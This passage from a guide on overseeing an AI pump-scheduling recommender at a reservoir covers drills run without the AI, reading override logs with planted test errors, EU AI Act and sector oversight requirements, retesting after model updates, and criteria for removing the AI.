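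The article recommends deciding in advance on the smallest set of people, information, communications and procedures that can still support safe decisions, then practising with it. Its proposed exercise gets harder in stages: a data source becomes unreliable, sensors disagree, part of the network goes down, and finally operators learn that they can no longer trust the AI, although it is still running. The article has no trial results, but the last stage is a good idea because operators will be more tempted to consult an AI that is running than one that is off.

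The reservoir's owner could hold a 24-hour drill every three months, after rehearsing it in a simulator. With extra water in the reservoir, engineers disconnect the recommender and everything that uses its output. The recommender keeps running where operators cannot see it, so engineers can compare the results later. The drill fails if the reservoir goes outside its safe limits, an operator cannot find a necessary figure without the AI, or another system unexpectedly stops, such as a maintenance planner that was using the forecast. The night shift needs its own drill, because the engineer who knows the old procedure may work only by day.

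A company with many sites can measure how dependent its operators have become on the AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns some operators to use the AI throughout and others never to use it. Other groups start or stop using it on different dates, so the company can detect any loss of skill. In simulations, this design removed the bias of simpler trials but gave less precise estimates, so it needs more operators. At a single reservoir, the only option is to compare each operator's performance from one drill to the next.

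### Reading the override log

After the acceptance tests, the log is the main evidence that the arrangement still works. It should record both accepted and rejected proposals, along with the inputs the operator saw.

| What to log | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Treat any change as a reason to investigate, not as a score |
| Reason | Look for repeated reasons, which usually mean that engineers should fix an input, a limit or the model |
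| Outcome | Compare what happened with a calculation of what the rejected choice would have done |
| Time to act | In takeovers, look at the slowest cases. In acceptances, look for times too short to read the screen |
| Failed overrides and monitor interventions | Find the cause of every one |

A falling override rate can mean that the model has improved or that operators have stopped paying attention. Suppose a company with 20 reservoirs receives 600 target proposals a month. In January, 60 are wrong, and operators catch 48 of them but also reject 11 good ones. By June the number of overrides has fallen from 59 to 24. Two very different changes could explain this:

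| | January | June, better model | June, less attentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 48 | 12 | 18 |
| Good proposals rejected | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Total overrides | 59 | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 12 | 3 | 42 |

The company can tell them apart with planted test cases. Each month, it adds 20 wrong proposals to the real ones. If the operators are as attentive as in January, they should catch about 16. If they are as inattentive as in the last column, they will catch about 6. Airport security uses the same method when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

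A planted proposal must never reach the pumps. If an operator accepts one, the pump controller blocks it and the screen immediately shows that it was a test. Operators should know that the company plants proposals, but not when, and should respond to every suspicious proposal as if it were real. The company should stop planting proposals during an emergency.

Twenty planted errors are enough to detect a large drop in attention but not a small one. Operators who usually catch 80% of errors will quite often catch only 14 of 20 by chance. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because even an inattentive operator would notice a target of 0.2 m.

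Planted cases matter most in processes where an error takes months to appear or is hidden by another safeguard, which is not the case at the reservoir. The person reviewing the log should also compare how long operators spend on each proposal over time. If they used to take 90 seconds and now accept in four, the company should find out why before the system makes another wrong proposal.

### What the law and sector guidance require

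In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. An assessor can match its main requirements, and the related duty on the organisation using the AI, to results from the tests:

| Requirement | Useful evidence |
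|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Simulator sessions with frozen and misleading inputs |
| They are aware of automation bias | Training records and results from planted cases |
| They can interpret, disregard, override or reverse the output | Operator trials and the override log |
| They can stop the system in a safe state | Bench tests of the selector and drills without the AI |
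| The organisation using the AI assigns competent people to oversee it | Results for each operator, including the night shift |

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension, because the dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready.

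The delay does not remove the duty to have competent overseers, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Suppliers and users must already support their staff's understanding of AI. Official standards are still to come. Once the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows them will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

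The Act treats AI used in water, gas, heating and electricity supply as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component. The reservoir's recommender may not be high-risk if it only finds cheap hours for pumping, but its owner should get legal advice if the same model also supplies a safety alarm. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A town that runs its own waterworks should check whether this last rule applies to it.

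Sector rules add further duties. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, under which the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. The principles do not replace each country's licensing rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning likewise distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that works with them as a team or acts more independently.

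Some of the most useful requirements for North American grids do not mention AI. NERC's standard TOP-010 requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, which would have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology rather than industrial control, so an assessor should start with existing requirements like this one.

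### Updates and retesting

A more accurate model can make the combined system of operator and model less safe. Suppose the old model makes 20 errors a year, mostly on public holidays, and experienced operators catch 18. An update reduces the errors to 12, but they now occur on windy days, and operators catch only half. Operators then accept six wrong proposals a year instead of two. In experiments reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that better models could reduce joint performance if their errors no longer matched what users had learned to expect.

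Engineers should therefore replay the past year's data through both versions and examine every night on which the targets differ by more than 20 cm. Operators then need to practise on the new model's errors before it goes live. How much else to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The same model retrained on newer data | Replay, a period without influence on the plant, and a simulator session |
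| A new input or type of model | The same tests, with all four faults, and the inventory of dependencies |
| Wider limits or a higher authority level | Every acceptance stage and the time-budget calculation |
| A new screen, network or pump controller | Bench tests of the override and trials with operators |
| A lasting change in demand or pumping capacity | The timetable, safe limits and recoverable region, then a drill |

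The owner should block automatic updates from the supplier, change one thing at a time and keep the previous version ready to restore. The record of each change should name who approved it and which tests they relied on. In the European Union, these records will also help show whether an older system has changed enough to come under the AI Act.

### When to remove the AI

Before the AI goes live, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it, the owner should set conditions for removing it, in addition to those for suspending it. Removal is the better choice if operators keep missing planted errors after more training, if drills show that the plant cannot run safely without the AI and the owner cannot fix this while the AI stays in use, or if nobody can maintain the model any longer.

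Poor value is also a good reason. If the reservoir's pumping costs £100,000 a year, the 1.8% saving available with half-metre margins is worth £1,800. A revised timetable can achieve most of that, and a few days of an engineer's time each year could cost more than the extra saving from the AI.

As the Mail & Guardian article suggests, the owner can reduce the AI's authority in steps, from acting to advising and then to supplying data. Before the last step, staff should update the timetable and pass a drill without the recommender. Engineers can then cancel its access to the control network and remove its forecasts from alarms, procedures and screens. They should also check the maintenance planner, which may still be using the last forecast it received.
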